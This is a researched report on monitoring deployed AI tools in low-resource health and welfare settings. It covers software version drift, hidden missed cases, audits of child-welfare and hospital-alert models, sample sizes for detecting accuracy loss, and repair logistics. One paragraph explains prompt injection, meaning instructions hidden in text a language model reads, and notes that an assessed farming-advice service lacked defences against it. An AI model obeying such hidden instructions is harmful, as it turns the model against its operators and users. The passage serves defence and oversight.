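Suppliers regularly release new versions of X-ray software under the same brand name. *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs* (Codlin, Vo and colleagues, 2025) tested two versions of a Korean product on stored X-rays from 2,708 people in Ho Chi Minh City, all of whom had laboratory results. At a threshold of 0.217, the older version had a sensitivity of 90.4% and a specificity of 45.8%. The newer version gave higher scores to both sick and healthy people, so at the same threshold sensitivity rose to 96.4% but specificity fell to 23.1%.

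A programme that installed the update and kept its threshold would have needed 570 more laboratory tests, an increase of 36%, to find 17 more people with tuberculosis. The new version's AUC was slightly higher, at 0.78 compared with 0.76, and it was clearly better for people who had had tuberculosis before. Once Codlin and colleagues raised the threshold to 0.480, it performed about as well as the old version. They complain that developers have given programmes too little guidance on how the software changes from version to version. They also cite studies that found shifts in scores between versions of CAD4TB and qXR.

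A supplier can also change or withdraw a model that runs on its own computers. Galdon Clavell and Magaard fear that the partnership between Anthropic and the Gates Foundation will leave many health, education and farming tools dependent on a single commercial model, with an uncertain future once subsidised access ends. An outright loss of access would be obvious. *From pilot to policy* (2026), an opinion article, says that several pilots of tuberculosis software in East Africa shut down when donors stopped paying for subscriptions and data storage. Accuracy is more likely to fall unnoticed if the supplier retires one model and sends a clinic's requests to its successor, which might handle questions in a local language less well. This is an inference from how hosted software works, and no one has measured it.

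Software that stays the same can also become less secure, because attackers discover new flaws and acquire better tools. If its operator does not install security fixes, an intruder could change a threshold or alter records while the screens looked normal. If the system uses a language model, an attacker may be able to manipulate it without breaking in, by hiding instructions in text that the model will read, such as a document or message. This is called prompt injection. Galdon Clavell and Magaard assessed a service that uses a language model to advise farmers in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar. Its developers had tested the answers carefully and had people review sensitive topics, but they had no structured defences against prompt injection and no plan for incidents involving AI. The assessment did not find that anyone had attacked the service.

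### Systems that stayed accurate

Google's eye-screening software appears to have stayed accurate in India. Aravind Eye Hospitals and other sites in Tamil Nadu used it to screen more than 600,000 patients. About once a quarter from January 2019 to July 2023, Google and its partners took a random sample of photographs, and three American eye specialists graded each one. Brant and colleagues analysed 4,537 of these photographs, from 45 sites. The software graded four patients' severe disease as moderate, but it also referred moderate cases, so everyone in the sample with severe disease got a referral.

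Brant and colleagues combined the results from all years and sites, so they do not show whether accuracy changed over time. But only four severe cases were graded too low in four and a half years, so a long or serious decline is unlikely. The figures may somewhat overstate the software's accuracy, because several of the researchers worked for Google, they left out photographs on which the graders could not agree, and they measured accuracy only on readable images. The software rejected 20.9% of the photographs, while the human graders rejected 13.1%. As in Thailand, patients whose photographs were rejected needed a referral.

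The team in Manila that worked out its own threshold for CAD4TB also maintained the system well. Carnimeo and colleagues started with a threshold of 25, and after two weeks saw that the software was referring 37.5% of people for laboratory tests, more than the 35% the laboratory could handle. They raised the threshold to 28, and about eight months later to 32. The team had radiologists on site and support from Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity, which bought two extra testing machines.

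### Why the errors stay hidden

Many of the models that Vela and colleagues tested predicted the next day's temperature or share price, so anyone could have checked the predictions a day later. A clinic that sends home a patient with tuberculosis may never learn that the patient had it. The patient may go to another hospital, get better for a while or die at home. Even if the clinic does find out, it must be able to link the result to the original score, and the Ghanaian hospitals had no way to do that.

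Clinics also tend to check the software's results only for the people it flags. In Uganda, Sung and colleagues screened 52,835 people and asked for sputum from those who scored above a threshold, which was 0.1 for most of the study. That left out the 43,886 people (83%) who scored below 0.1. To estimate sensitivity, the researchers had to assume how many of these people had tuberculosis. They thought 0.1% was most likely, based on another Ugandan study in which everyone had a laboratory test. That assumption implies about 44 undetected cases and gives the 79.1% sensitivity mentioned above. If the share was instead 0.3%, the estimated national prevalence, there were about 132 undetected cases and sensitivity was only 65.6%. Nobody can tell from the software's records which figure is right, because the scores and test results would be the same in both cases.

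False alarms are easier to notice than missed cases. If an update raises the scores, as in the Vietnamese study, the laboratory gets more samples and somebody complains about the workload. If an update lowers them, the laboratory has less to do and the share of positive tests may rise, so the programme can seem more efficient while it sends sick people home. The Manila team's limit on referrals would have caught a rise in scores but not a fall.

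The software's errors can become even harder to detect as staff come to rely on it, because their diagnoses become a less independent check. In Maputo, the missed cases could be counted because doctors had diagnosed patients without using the scores. Had they trusted the software, they might have sent some of the 58 patients home without a diagnosis. The clinic's records would then have listed those patients as healthy, and the software's measured sensitivity would have gone up.

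It is uncertain how often this happens in poorly staffed clinics. A health worker with no specialist to ask, as in Datta's story, could plausibly rely too much on the software, but Datta does not measure over-reliance. People also do not always defer to software. The Thai nurses were annoyed when the system rejected images that they thought showed healthy eyes, and they sometimes wasted time trying to retake or edit them.

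Summary figures can also be misleading. The AUC measures only how well a model ranks people, so it would stay the same if an update added 0.2 to everybody's score. In the Vietnamese comparison, the AUC rose slightly while specificity at the old threshold fell by half. An official who saw only the AUC would have approved the update.

### A child-welfare model in Latin America

An audit of a national child-welfare system shows how several of these problems can occur together. In 2019 and 2020 Eticas, Galdon Clavell and Magaard's organisation, examined a model that scores 3.9 million children in a Latin American country that the auditors leave unnamed for confidentiality. The model uses 280 variables from the census, schools, criminal records and other official sources. Every month it produces lists for local childhood offices in pilot municipalities, with alerts for the highest-scoring 5% of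 children.

The model predicted whether a child would enter a protection programme that involves separation from the family, but the government presented its scores as a measure of the child's vulnerability. The developers had tried five possible targets and chosen this one because the model could predict it best. But many abused or neglected children never enter such a programme, because there are too few places, a judge decides otherwise or the agency never hears of them. The model therefore identified children who resembled the agency's past cases, and could overlook the kinds of children the agency had always missed. The target could also change over time. If judges became more reluctant to separate families, children in the same circumstances would become less likely to enter a programme.

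The developers reported an AUC of 0.94. But at the threshold that triggered alerts, the model detected only 73% of the children who were later separated and scored the rest as not at risk. Galdon Clavell and Magaard warn that a caseworker who hears that the model is "94 percent accurate" may wrongly dismiss the case of a child without an alert. They did not measure how often this happened.

About three in every 1,000 children enter a separation programme. Among 10,000 typical children, roughly 30 will enter one and 500 will receive an alert. At a detection rate of 73%, the alerts will include 22 of those 30. The other 478 alerts, or 96%, will be for children who will not be separated, though some of them may still need help. The AUC can be high even when most alerts are wrong because it does not depend on how common an event is, although Galdon Clavell and Magaard say that the rarity of separation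 inflates it. The model is still far better than chance, since a child with an alert is about 15 times as likely to be separated as the average child. It could help an office decide whom to visit first, but the lack of an alert is a poor reason not to visit a child.

The developers left 16- and 17-year-olds, and children without information about their parents, out of both the training and the test data. The system still scored these children every month, though nobody had ever tested its scores for them. This failure was present when the system was deployed, but no accuracy figure from the test data could have revealed it.

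The auditors also found large differences between groups. The model rated children who were citizens as high-risk 1.62 times as often as foreign children, probably in part because many migrant children lack a national identity number and so are poorly recorded. Indigenous children got higher risk predictions than others even though the developers had deliberately excluded indigenous status, and excluding it made the difference harder to monitor. Children with a relative who had been through the protection agency were almost nine times as likely to get a high-risk prediction. That may reflect real danger, but each alert can also bring a family more contact with the agency, which can raise later risk scores. Scores rose as parents' education and local incomes fell, which led the auditors to describe the model as a detector of poverty.

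Some signs of danger were too rare for the model to learn from. For example, the records showed substance abuse by the mother for only 0.3% of children, yet the model gave this variable a large weight. The auditors recommended handling such cases with explicit rules. They delivered their report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never published it, so outsiders cannot check the findings or learn whether anyone acted on them. Galdon Clavell and Magaard assume the system is still running.

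### Robot Laura in Brazil

Eticas published a fuller account of Robot Laura, a program that warns hospital staff when a patient is getting worse. It uses the last five sets of vital signs, such as blood pressure and oxygen level, taken over 24 hours. By 2021 it had processed more than 8.6 million patient visits at 40 Brazilian hospitals and clinics. The auditors analysed 2,874 records that the developer had supplied from one hospital in southern Brazil.

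The developers had trained the program to predict death in hospital and set it to accept more false alarms so that it would miss few patients. It predicted death for 31.2% of men, of whom 17.4% died, and for 26.2% of women, of whom 12.3% died. It missed only 5% to 6% of cases. Some of the false alarms may have been successes, because when an alarm brings a doctor in time to save the patient, the records show a wrong prediction.

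The averages did not show a problem with the program's predictions for younger women. Among patients aged 18 to 39, 67.9% of alarms for men were correct, but only 39.3% of alarms for women were. Part of that gap may exist because a smaller share of women died, and alarms are less often correct when deaths are rarer. That alone does not explain why the program also missed a larger share of cases among women under 60, by more than the auditors' limit for differences between groups. Moving the alarm threshold for younger women would reduce either false alarms or missed cases but increase the other. The auditors recommended recalibrating the program and warning hospitals that it underestimated the risk for women aged 18 to 39.

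### How much weak institutions explain

Many of these failures did not depend on a lack of staff or money at the site. In the five-country study, a single organisation ran all the X-rays through the same software, so the gap between India and the Philippines could reflect differences in patients or image quality, but not in how well clinics supervised the software. The child-welfare model belonged to a national ministry with detailed records on millions of children. Its developers had worked with an academic centre on another continent, but they made their most serious mistakes in the design.

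Rich health systems make similar mistakes. allAfrica's *Smarter Healthcare, Unequal Outcomes?* (2026) recounts a 2019 study of an American algorithm that measured patients' medical need by how much had been spent on them. Less had been spent on Black patients than on others with comparable needs, so the algorithm gave them lower risk scores and they were less likely to get extra care. As in the child-welfare case, the developers chose a target that was easy to find in the records but differed from what they wanted to know.

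Regulators in rich countries have not ensured that companies publish regular checks either. American regulators approved the first eye-screening AI in 2018. In 2025, Brant and colleagues believed theirs was the first large study of how any such product with American or European approval had performed after deployment.

Weak institutions probably matter more for how long a failure lasts. At Sonipat nobody could recognise a wrong report, whereas the Manila team noticed an excess of referrals within two weeks. This comparison is only suggestive, because the sites differed in many other ways and Datta's story is not backed by data. India's eye-screening programme shows that a rural clinic does not need its own experts if a capable partner checks its results. The partner there was Google, which could call on 20 American ophthalmologists.

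Published studies contain little evidence about clinics without a research partner. Researchers were present at nearly every site with accuracy figures, so the studies probably understate how long failures go unnoticed.

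## What it takes to detect a fall in accuracy

Suppose a clinic screens patients for tuberculosis with software that catches 90% of cases, and after some change the software catches only 80%. The clinic now sends home twice as many sick people, but nothing on the screen looks different. To detect the drop, the clinic needs a baseline, a sample of patients, a reference test for each of them, a comparison with the baseline, a rule for when to raise an alarm, and someone responsible for acting on it.

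### From baseline to alarm

The baseline is how accurate the system was at that site when it worked acceptably. A supplier's published figure can be a poor substitute. *Evaluation and Monitoring* (2026), a handbook chapter for academic hospitals, gives the example of the Epic Sepsis Model, which predicts a life-threatening reaction to infection. The supplier reported an AUC of about 0.76 to 0.83. Researchers at Michigan Medicine tested the model on their own patients and got 0.63. Hundreds of health systems had already installed the model by the time the researchers published this result.

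The chapter recommends that a hospital first test a model on its own past records and then run it in shadow mode, in which the model scores real patients but the staff treating them don't see the scores. This keeps the doctors' diagnoses independent of the model, as they were in Maputo, so the hospital can check the model's scores against them.

Next, somebody has to choose which patients to check. The sample should be random and must include people whom the software cleared, because every case it missed is among them. Otherwise the clinic has to guess how many cases the software missed, as the researchers in Uganda did.

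Each person in the sample then needs a reference test. For tuberculosis this could be a laboratory test such as Xpert, and for eye disease a specialist's reading of the photograph. No laboratory test can check a language model's advice on treatment, so doctors have to read the patient's record and judge the advice. They often disagree with each other.

The operator compares the results with the baseline and reports the problem if accuracy has fallen too far. *Evaluation and Monitoring* advises hospitals to decide at the start what would make them switch a tool off, because otherwise they tend to wait until the problem is undeniable.

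The alarm is useful only if it reaches someone who can respond. Gaube, Langer and colleagues argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) that an organisation must explicitly assign people to oversight and train them. Those people need enough understanding to recognise a problem and enough control to act on it. If they have the responsibility without the control, the organisation only appears to be overseeing its AI, as when a nurse sees that the software is missing cases but cannot change its threshold or suspend it.

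A check can detect a fall in accuracy but come late. Scientific American's *Health Care AI Requires a Lot of Expensive Humans to Run* describes a University of Pennsylvania program that predicts which cancer patients are likely to die and reminds doctors to discuss those patients' wishes with them. A routine check found that the program's predictions had become 7 percentage points worse during the COVID-19 pandemic. Ravi Parikh, who led the study of the program, said the program had failed hundreds of times to prompt a conversation.

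### How many people a clinic has to test

A small sample can't distinguish a real fall in sensitivity from bad luck. Let *p*₀ be the baseline sensitivity and *p*₁ the lower level that the clinic wants to be able to detect. The number of confirmed true cases it needs is approximately

*n* = [1.645 √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.842 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))]² / (*p*₀ − *p*₁)²

The 1.645 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% in a one-sided test, which can detect only a fall. The 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting the fall. For a fall from 90% to 80%, the formula gives (0.494 + 0.337)² / 0.01, or about 69 cases.

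If 2% of the people screened have the disease, the clinic must give reference tests to about 3,450 people to find 69 cases. If the software correctly clears 90% of healthy people, it will have cleared about 3,050 of the 3,450. Testing those people is an added expense, because routine care would normally test only the people the software flagged.

A clinic that screens 300 people a month and gives a random tenth of them the reference test does 30 reference tests a month, so it would need 115 months, more than nine years, to detect this fall. If 100 such clinics pooled their results, they would need just over a month. The table shows the same calculation for other falls from a baseline of 90%.

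| Sensitivity falls to | True cases needed | People to test | Months for one clinic | Months for 100 clinics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 85% | 253 | 12,650 | 422 | 4.2 |
| 80% | 69 | 3,450 | 115 | 1.2 |
| 70% | 20 | 1,000 | 33 | 0.3 |
| 60% | 10 | 500 | 17 | 0.2 |

A clinic on its own could therefore detect a collapse in accuracy within a year or two, but not a moderate decline. In the 115 months it takes to detect a fall to 80%, the software would miss about 69 more cases than it would have at 90%. If the same fault affected 100 clinics, the total number of extra cases missed before they detected it would be about 6,900 if each monitored alone, compared with about 69 if they pooled their results.

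These numbers depend on several assumptions, most of them optimistic. The formula treats the baseline as known exactly. If the clinic has to measure the baseline itself, it needs about 157 true cases before the change and another 157 after it. The formula also assumes the reference test is always right. If the test tends to miss the same patients as the software, the software's sensitivity will look higher than it is.

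The formula is an approximation. With 69 cases, a clinic would raise the alarm if the software missed 12 or more. That rule has a 4% chance of a false alarm and a 75% chance of detecting a fall to 80%, by exact calculation. These chances apply to a single test. A programme that ran a separate test every month, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

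The formula also treats patients' results as independent, although patients who see the same clinician or use the same machine tend to have similar results. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, increased the sample for a Kenyan trial by half to allow for this. The same increase would raise 69 cases to 104. The 100 clinics would probably need a smaller increase, because each contributes less than one case on average.

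Pooling the clinics' results helps only if they share the fault. If sensitivity fell to 80% at ten of the 100 clinics and stayed at 90% elsewhere, the pooled figure would fall only to 89%. Detecting that drop would require about 5,700 true cases, which the clinics would take almost eight years to collect. Pooled results would quickly reveal a faulty software update that every clinic installs, but not a worn X-ray detector at one clinic.

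### Cheaper signals and their blind spots

Because few clinics can afford thousands of extra laboratory tests, most will depend on cheaper methods.

One method is a control chart, on which staff plot a routine figure every month, such as the number of patients flagged, and look for values outside the range expected by chance. In the example clinic, the software flags about 35 of the 300 people screened each month, and any number from 19 to 51 is within three standard deviations. A large shift in scores, like the one after the Vietnamese software update, would push the number outside this range. Unlike the Manila team's cap on referrals, the chart also has a lower limit.

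But if sensitivity fell from 90% to 80% and nothing else changed, the share of people flagged would drop only from 11.6% to 11.4%, or less than one patient a month at each clinic. Even the 100 clinics together would flag only about 60 fewer people than the usual 3,480, and chance alone often causes a difference of that size.

Another method is to monitor the inputs. A program can compare the brightness of this month's X-rays or the ages of the patients with those in the baseline period, and warn staff if they differ. This method needs no reference tests, and it can quickly reveal a new detector or a fault in the data feed. But some changes in inputs are harmless, so staff would have to investigate false alarms. The method can also miss a real decline in accuracy, as it would have for some of the models Vela and colleagues tested.

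Operators of hosted models can regularly rerun a fixed set of test cases with known answers. If the results change, the supplier has probably changed the model. Codlin and colleagues compared two software versions in much the same way. This method is useless for a program that never changes, because the results will always be the same. Language models can also answer the same question differently from one minute to the next. A team at Mass General Brigham in Boston had this problem with a tool for genetic counsellors, according to Scientific American. An operator would have to run each case several times to tell a change in the model from its usual variation. The operator should also keep the cases private so that no supplier can train on them.

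Users' reactions are very easy to collect. *Evaluation and Monitoring* suggests that hospitals check every week or month how often staff reject a model's recommendations. A high rate can mean that the model is inaccurate or that it presents accurate advice badly, while a low rate does not prove that the model is accurate, since staff may be accepting wrong answers. A patient whom the software wrongly clears has no reason to complain until the disease gets worse.

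Operational indicators, such as response times and the share of messages delivered, show when a service is slow or broken, but not whether its answers are right.

### Who monitors in practice

The best surveys cover American hospitals. According to a University of Minnesota summary, Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues' *Current Use And Evaluation Of Artificial Intelligence And Predictive Models* (2025) found that 61% of hospitals with predictive models had evaluated them for accuracy and 44% for bias. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that local testing was more common at hospitals that had higher profit margins, belonged to health systems or built their own models. Nong said that hospitals with fewer resources were buying off-the-shelf products that may not suit their patients.

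*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) gives newer figures from a national survey in 2024. Among hospitals that used predictive AI, 79% said they did some evaluation or monitoring after installing a model, and 58% did so for all or most of their models. The share that had tested all or most of their models for accuracy rose from 63% in 2023 to 71% in 2024.

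| Type of hospital | Uses predictive AI | Users that monitor all or most models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 37% | 38% |
| Member of a multi-hospital system | 86% | 62% |
| Critical access (very small and remote) | 50% | 47% |
| Not critical access | 80% | 61% |
| Government-owned | 44% | 48% |
| Non-profit | 80% | 56% |
| For-profit | 69% | 81% |

The hospitals least likely to use predictive AI are generally also the least likely to monitor it. The gap between independent hospitals and members of health systems may exist partly because a system can check a model once for all its hospitals. The survey asked whether hospitals had evaluated models with data from "your hospital or health system", so a member hospital could count a check done by its head office.

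These figures probably overstate how much hospitals monitor their models. Hospitals reported on themselves, about half of those invited did not respond, and a hospital that had checked a model once after installation could count that as monitoring. Robert Califf, then head of the US Food and Drug Administration, said he did not believe any health system in the country could validate an AI algorithm in clinical use.

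Responsibility is also unclear in some hospitals. Eighteen percent said they did not know whether they did any monitoring. Three-quarters named more than one body as accountable for evaluating models, and a quarter named four. Several bodies may catch more problems than one, but each may also assume that another is evaluating the models.

Detecting a fall in accuracy takes a lot of staff time. Nigam Shah, chief data scientist of Stanford's health system, told Scientific American that an audit of two models there for fairness and reliability took 115 hours of work over eight to ten months. A hospital with one IT technician could hardly do such an audit for every model it uses.

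No comparable survey seems to exist for poorer countries. Endless Health and The Agency Fund, two organisations that work on AI in the social sector, write that most organisations evaluate AI in fragmented ways that nobody can repeat. They give no figures, and they offer their own evaluation tools as a remedy.

### PROMPTS in Kenya and Ghana

Jacaranda Health, a non-profit, has spent ten years building and running PROMPTS, a text-message service for pregnant women and new mothers. By November 2026 it had reached 4.4 million mothers in four African countries, according to Williams (2026), *How one SMS service keeps AI working for 4.4 million mothers*. Mothers send about 10,000 questions a day. AI answers most of them and passes urgent ones, such as reports of bleeding, to clinical staff, as Jacaranda's Sathy Rajasekharan explains in Fast Forward's *Sathy Rajasekharan is Transforming Maternal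 Healthcare With AI*. AWS's undated customer story, *Jacaranda Health case study*, puts AI's share at 70%, which would leave about 3,000 questions a day for people to handle.

Jacaranda's technical and clinical teams track a PROMPTS Health Score made up of five indicators: how long mothers take to enrol, the share who consent, the share of outgoing messages that arrive, the share of incoming questions the helpdesk resolves, and how long data takes to pass between the messaging system, the model and the helpdesk.

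In Ghana, response times rose over a month from under 2 seconds to as much as 45 seconds. Ordinary outage monitors showed nothing wrong because no server was offline. Jacaranda's staff found that about 5% of the 27,000 Ghanaian mothers on the service had no recorded pregnancy status, and that the system was repeatedly trying to process their records. Once the staff fixed this, the load returned to normal.

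In 2024 Jacaranda noticed that a few mothers had each sent more than 100 questions in six months. The conversation logs showed that they were resending the same question because replies were slow. The model's confidence had been too low for it to answer, so the questions had gone to the helpdesk. Jacaranda retrained the model on more topics, and replies became faster. But the model was now answering questions that people had previously answered, so its accuracy on the new topics mattered more.

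None of the five indicators measures whether the answers are correct. Jacaranda has other checks for that. After each reply, PROMPTS asks the mother whether her question was answered, though she may be satisfied with a wrong answer. A second AI tool scores each draft, and the service sends only those that score above 90%, according to Citizen Digital's *PROMPTS*. But if both tools lack the same information, the first one's mistakes will pass the second one's check. Doctors would need to read a random sample of the answers that passed to find out how often that happens.

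Most of this evidence comes from Jacaranda itself. Williams based the article on Jacaranda's guide and was still waiting for answers to questions. PROMPTS also does not show what a ministry could do after a handover, because Jacaranda still largely runs the service in Kenya, according to the Mulago Foundation's *Jacaranda Health*.

### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who train for three years and then do a year's internship. During a visit, Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends the clinician's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o and displays a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician must acknowledge a red alert before continuing but can ignore the advice.

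*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied nearly 40,000 visits at 15 of the clinics between January and April 2025. Penda randomly gave half the clinicians at each clinic access to AI Consult and ran it in shadow mode for the rest. A panel of 108 doctors, who did not know which clinicians had access, then rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits. In the main period, from March onwards, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of these clinicians' patients said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other clinicians' patients, a difference that could be due to chance.

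Korom and colleagues work for Penda, OpenAI and Nairobi County, and OpenAI paid for the study. Random assignment and blinded ratings make bias less likely, but the doctors judged only what the clinicians had written down. AI Consult encouraged longer notes, so some of the apparent improvement may be better documentation.

Before the study, Penda's quality team reviewed 100 random cases from an earlier version of the tool and found no unsafe advice in the 99 it could judge, though with a sample of this size the true rate could still be as high as 3%. During the study, managers could view the inputs and outputs of more than 8,000 model calls a day, but they focused on the "left in red" rate, the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved. In the first month, this rate was only slightly lower for clinicians who could see the alerts than for those who could not, so many clinicians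 were evidently missing or ignoring the alerts. After Penda began weekly coaching and showed clinicians how they compared with their colleagues, the rate fell to 20% among those with the tool and stayed at about 40% in the other group.

The dashboards did not show every problem. Staff who sat with clinicians during visits found that replies arrived too late to be useful, because the system slowed when many clinicians used it at once. Engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. In the same early period, an infant with fever and low oxygen died after AI Consult had produced several red alerts. Red alerts were not reliably visible at the time, and Penda does not know whether the clinician saw them. A check of the model's accuracy would have counted these alerts as successes.

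The doctors' ratings also show that Penda would have missed diagnostic errors by reviewing only red alerts. Of the visits that ended with a green signal for diagnosis, 20.5% contained a diagnostic error, compared with 46.2% of those that ended with a red one. For the choice of laboratory tests and other investigations, the error rate did not differ significantly by colour.

Errors this common take far fewer checks to monitor than missed cases of a rare disease. The study's figures imply diagnostic errors in about 29% of visits with AI Consult. By the same formula as before, detecting a rise to 39% would take about 135 randomly chosen records, compared with 3,450 laboratory tests in the tuberculosis example. However, the reference test is weak, because two doctors rating the same visit agreed only modestly better than chance on whether it contained an error.

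Language models could do some of this reading. Two OpenAI models agreed with the doctors more often than the doctors agreed with one another. When they rated how well clinicians had taken a patient's history, for example, the models came within one point of a doctor's rating about 87% of the time, compared with 78% for a second doctor. But the models also estimated larger benefits from AI Consult than the doctors did. One put the reduction in treatment errors at 21.5%, compared with the doctors' 12.7%. Korom and colleagues suggest that language models may give higher ratings to notes written with a language model's help. An operator that uses such graders should therefore keep comparing a sample of their ratings with doctors' ratings.

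Agweyu and colleagues then tested AI Consult in a randomised trial with 9,691 patients. The Gates Foundation funded the trial and researchers from outside Penda led it, although some Penda staff took part. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of those whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the estimate favoured the tool but was compatible with no effect. Expert reviewers found better diagnoses, treatment plans and notes in the records of clinicians who had the tool.

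The trial also shows that users' reactions can be misleading. The experts judged 92% of 1,000 red alerts to be mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, yet clinicians fully followed only 19.5% of them. A manager who looked only at how often staff followed the advice might have concluded that the model was failing.

Pat«outcomes» would be the most meaningful thing to monitor, but serious ones, such as hospital admissions and deaths, are rare in primary care. Agweyu and colleagues report that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in such events. Penda's clinics together record about 400,000 visits a year, so the whole network would need at least three months to see that many patients, and an average clinic would need at least four years.

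## Repairing the system and correcting its decisions

The best evidence on how long it takes to fix a system once its operator knows it has failed, and on what speeds up the repair, comes from handpumps. Nagel, Beach and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating Cellular Instrumentation on Rural Handpumps to Improve Service Delivery*, put sensors in 181 pumps in rural Rwanda and compared three ways of organising repairs over seven months. The sensors recorded whether people were pumping and whether water was reaching the basin, and sent the data over the mobile network.

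The same charity, Living Water International, repaired all the pumps. *Remote Monitoring of Handpump Functionality* (2018), a review of the study by the Water Institute at UNC, describes the arrangements. For 84 pumps, the charity kept its existing system, in which villagers or officials reported a breakdown and two part-time technicians came when their other work, such as installing new pumps, allowed. For another 50, technicians on motorcycles regularly visited every pump, broken or not. For the remaining 47, a manager in the capital watched the sensor data and sent out a dedicated team of two technicians with a pickup truck. The charity did not use the sensor data for the first two groups.

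| Repair service | Median days to first attempt | Median days to successful repair | Average share of time pumps worked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On request | 143 | 152 | 68% |
| Regular rounds | 40 | 57 | 73% |
| Sensors and a dedicated team | 20 | 21 | 91% |

The motorcycle technicians reached broken pumps much sooner than the part-time ones, but they had to call in another team when a job needed tools or materials they did not carry. This probably explains the gap of more than two weeks between their first attempts and their successful repairs. The team with the truck seems to have finished most jobs on its first visit.

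The third group had both the sensors and the dedicated team, so the study cannot show how much each contributed. A dedicated team might have done nearly as well if villagers had phoned in breakdowns. The pumps repaired on request were also in different districts from the others, and the researchers did not assign pumps to the groups fully at random.

A trial in Kyuso, a rural district east of Nairobi, comes closer to separating the effect of sensors from that of a repair service. A University of Oxford team ran a free repair service there in 2013 and cut the average pump repair time from 27 days to three, according to SDSN TReNDS's *Handpump Data Improves Water Access*. Some pumps had sensors, and villagers phoned in faults for the others. The Water Institute at UNC reports that repairs took just under four days on average when villagers phoned and two days when the pump had a sensor. So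 the repair service accounts for about 23 of the days saved, and the sensors for only about two more. Even those two days are uncertain, because the team did not choose at random which pumps got sensors. Some of the 23 days may have been saved because the repairs were free, since villages previously had to collect the money first.

Before the trial, the median wait for a repair was six days, but 7% of pumps stayed broken for a whole year. The quicker half of the repairs can account for at most three of the 24 days saved on average, so nearly all the improvement came from shortening the longer waits.

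### When information helps and when mechanics help more

Sensors and call centres cost money that a charity could spend on spare parts or another mechanic. Zhai, Parker and colleagues studied this choice in *Keep the Water Flowing*, using 47,240 records from charities in Malawi, the Central African Republic and Ethiopia. The Malawian charity phones every village every three months to ask about its pump. The Ethiopian charity relies on villages to call. The charity in the Central African Republic has no call centre for rural areas and sends its mechanics on fixed rounds.

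Zhai and colleagues built a Markov decision process, a mathematical model for making a series of choices when each one affects the conditions for the next. They divided each area's pumps into clusters. In each period a team of mechanics visits one cluster, repairs the broken pumps and replaces worn parts in the working ones. Parts cost about $61 for a major repair and $12.50 for preventive maintenance. The longer a cluster has gone without a visit, the more likely its pumps are to have broken down. The researchers estimated these probabilities from the charities' records.

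Before each visit, the manager knows how many pumps in each cluster villagers have reported broken and how long ago the mechanics last went there. Suppose a cluster has *N* pumps, of which villagers have reported *b* broken. Let *p* be the probability that a pump has broken down since the last visit, and *q* the probability that a village reports a breakdown. The expected number of broken pumps is

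*b* + (*N* − *b*)(1 − *q*)*p*

With 20 pumps, two reports, *p* = 0.3 and *q* = 0.5, the manager should expect 4.7 broken pumps. If every village reported its breakdowns, *q* would be 1 and only the two reported pumps would be broken. The model then finds the order of visits that minimizes long-run downtime.

Zhai and colleagues compared this plan with the charities' existing practice in nine combinations of place and year. On average, it cut modelled downtime by 41.4%, with a range from 7.1% to 61.9%. The table gives one example from each country, in pump-days without water. (The Ethiopian figures cover eight months.)

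| Area | Existing practice | With preventive maintenance added | With a better schedule as well |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Somba, Malawi, 2019 | 12,335 | 6,270 | 6,090 |
| Berbérati, Central African Republic, 2022 | 16,513 | 12,427 | 7,478 |
| Western Zone, Ethiopia, 2020 | 21,682 | 15,457 | 11,481 |

In Somba, almost all the gain came from servicing pumps before they broke. In Berbérati, more than half came from the new schedule, because mechanics had been visiting small clusters too often and large ones too rarely. The gains were smallest in Malawi in 2022, because by then the charity had trained villagers to make repairs, which left less for visiting mechanics to improve. Villagers in Somba made 114 repairs that year, up from 52 in 2019.

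Nobody has tested these schedules in the field, and the real gains would probably be smaller. In the model, every pump works perfectly after a visit, but MacAllister and colleagues found sites where water moved through the rock too slowly for any mechanic to help. The cost estimates also leave out mechanics' wages, although some schedules require many more visits.

In further simulations, Zhai and colleagues varied how many breakdowns villagers reported. When mechanics had time to spare, good information was useful, and the best simple rule was to go where villagers had reported the most broken pumps. When the mechanics could not keep up with breakdowns, it was better to visit whichever cluster had waited longest, because its unreported pumps were probably broken too. If the charity cared only about cost, extra information made little difference to its schedule. The researchers advise charities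 with little money to buy better parts and expand their repair teams before collecting more data.

This advice is compatible with the Rwandan result, in which the group with sensors did best, because the Rwandan team had only 47 pumps to look after and could act on what the sensors showed. In Berbérati two teams covered 693. In *Ensemble machine learning and forecasting can achieve 99% uptime for rural handpumps*, Wilson, Coyle and Thomas (2017) used sensor data from 42 Kenyan pumps to simulate a service that predicts and detects breakdowns. To keep pumps working 99% of the time, the service needed two call-outs per pump a year if staff responded within a day, but 22 if they took a week. The researchers' affiliations include the company that made the sensors, yet their result suggests that sensors are of limited use to a slow repair service.

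The advice to put repair before information only partly applies to AI. A mechanic can see on arrival whether a pump is dry, but an engineer can't see whether a clinic's software is missing patients, so some monitoring has to come first. But a clinic that can neither adjust its software nor stop using it gains little from a monthly accuracy report. It might do better to spend part of the money for monthly reports on someone who can act on a yearly report.

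### What an operator can repair alone

An institution can fix some faults in an AI system itself, but only the supplier can fix others. The table shows who can usually fix each kind of fault, although contracts differ.

| Repair | Who usually controls it | What the operator can do alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Change the threshold | The operator or its ministry, if the software and contract allow it | Choose a new threshold and test it on local patients |
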